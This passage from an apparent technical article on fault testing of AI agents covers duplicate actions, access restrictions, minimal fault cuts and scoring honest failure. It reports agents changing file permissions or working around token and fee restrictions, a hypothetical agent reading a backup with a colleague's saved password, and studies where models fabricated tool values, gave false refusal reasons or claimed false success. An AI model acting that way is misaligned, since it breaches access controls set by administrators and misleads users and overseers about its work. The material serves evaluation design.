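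Checks that compare only the final state can miss a repeated ticket update, because applying the same update twice can leave the ticket with the same contents as applying it once. Xu detected the repetition because the receiving system kept a separate record of every effect. The tester has to decide for each action whether repetition counts as failure, since a second identical update may be harmless but a second refund is not.

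A fallback can also avoid duplicates without finishing the job. The full runtime marks an action as complete only if it has saved evidence. When Xu caused saving that evidence to fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. A check that only counted duplicates would rate these trials as successes.

These results show that the outcome check for a revenue task ending with an email should confirm that the figure is correct, that the mail server accepted exactly one report, and that the agent left the accounts unchanged. The model responses were recorded, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a live agent would choose to retry.

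### Fallbacks that go around a restriction

RetryRealistic includes files that the operating system blocks the agent from reading. In the ordinary tests, the agent can't change the file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed it to do so on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on them rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. They count the successful runs as correct recoveries.

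Whether that is the right verdict depends on why access to the file was restricted. Changing the permissions was a repair if someone had set them by mistake, but a breach if an administrator meant to keep the agent out. The agent sees the same error message in both cases, so the tester has to state in the task what the agent is allowed to change.

Outside fault tests, agents also bypass restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.

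The search should record an unauthorised fallback separately from successes and failures. Suppose D and H are down, and the agent uses a colleague's saved password to read a backup database. Adding that path as a support would make the system look more robust than its rules allow it to be. Recording the run as a failure would make {D, H} look like a cut, even though the agent could have opened the exported file, which it was allowed to use. The tester should block the unauthorised route and repeat the run.

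A company might also run a separate search that counts every path, authorised or not. The cuts from that search show what would stop the agent altogether, which is useful for testing access controls, whereas those from the restricted search show when legitimate work would stop.

### What an agent should do under a true cut

When R and C are both down and the agent has no other legitimate source for the rate, it should report that it can't complete the task. A good report includes the sources that failed, the dollar figure the agent obtained, and what someone could do next. The agent should not claim to have a euro figure.

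The search still counts this run as a failure. If the check counted an honest report as success, the tester would see D in the trace, add the clause (D) and lose the cut {R, C}. ToolMaze counts stopping as success when no path remains, which makes sense for comparing agents but would break a fault search. The tester should record separately whether the agent produced the outcome and whether it reported truthfully.

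*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of this situation. Each question asked for a value that only one tool could supply, and the tool returned the same unusable result every time the model called it. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.1% of 688 questions. Most of these responses stated a value that the tool had not supplied. The count also included refusals that gave a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to account balances when the model had a tool for retrieving them.

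The model was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", and never when the tool reported an error. Overall dishonesty fell to 0.87% when the model had to write, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed.

That remedy may not work for the 32,000 example. A redacted or garbled value looks wrong once the model considers it, but half a table can look complete, so the agent may not notice a problem to report. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to fabricate, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs overall but did not fall for partial data.

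Agents sometimes misreport visible failures too, especially under pressure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a request and a failed tool call, then had people assess 3,600 replies. A reply counted as a false success if it claimed, without support, that the unavailable action or task had succeeded. One policy asked only for a helpful and accurate reply, another told the model to disclose the failure and make no unsupported claims, and the last required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

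| Instructions | False success | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 74.9% |
| Disclose the failure | 9.3% | 89.2% |
| Four required fields | 0.8% | 98.8% |

In four fifths of the tasks, the user's request pressured the model, for instance by demanding a choice between fixed answers or asking it to hide the failure. Among the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, forced choices led to false success in 85% of replies under the ordinary instructions, while neutral requests led to almost none. A tester who uses only neutral requests may therefore overestimate an agent's honesty.

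Every task in that study was blocked, so the study can't show whether the required fields would also make an agent give up when a tool works. A fault search can provide unblocked tasks for comparison, because removing one fault from a minimal cut reopens a path. The tester can give the agent the same task under {R, C} and then under {R} alone.

| Agent's response | R and C disabled | Only R disabled |
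|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | Look for an unlisted path or a lucky guess | Success |
| Truthful report that the agent could not finish | Best available result | Missed path |
| Wrong figure stated as fact | False success | False success |
| Refusal with a false reason | Misleading report | Missed path and misleading report |

An agent that always gives up would score perfectly when both sources are disabled but fail whenever C still works. The tester should report results for the two cases separately, since an average would hide that failure. A run that ends without any output or exceeds its time limit shouldn't count as an honest report, although Kaynar and colleagues include runs without an answer in their honest failures.

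If the tester needs a single score, it should penalise wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains by answering only if

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

Plain accuracy sets *k* to zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong revenue figure would do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, *k* is 4 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Even at *k* = 1, where each fabrication cancels a correct answer, DeepSeek-V4's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 among the RetryRealistic agents is 18.2 points, compared with 4.7 on plain accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scores below zero at *k* = 1, so an agent that always declined to answer would have scored higher.
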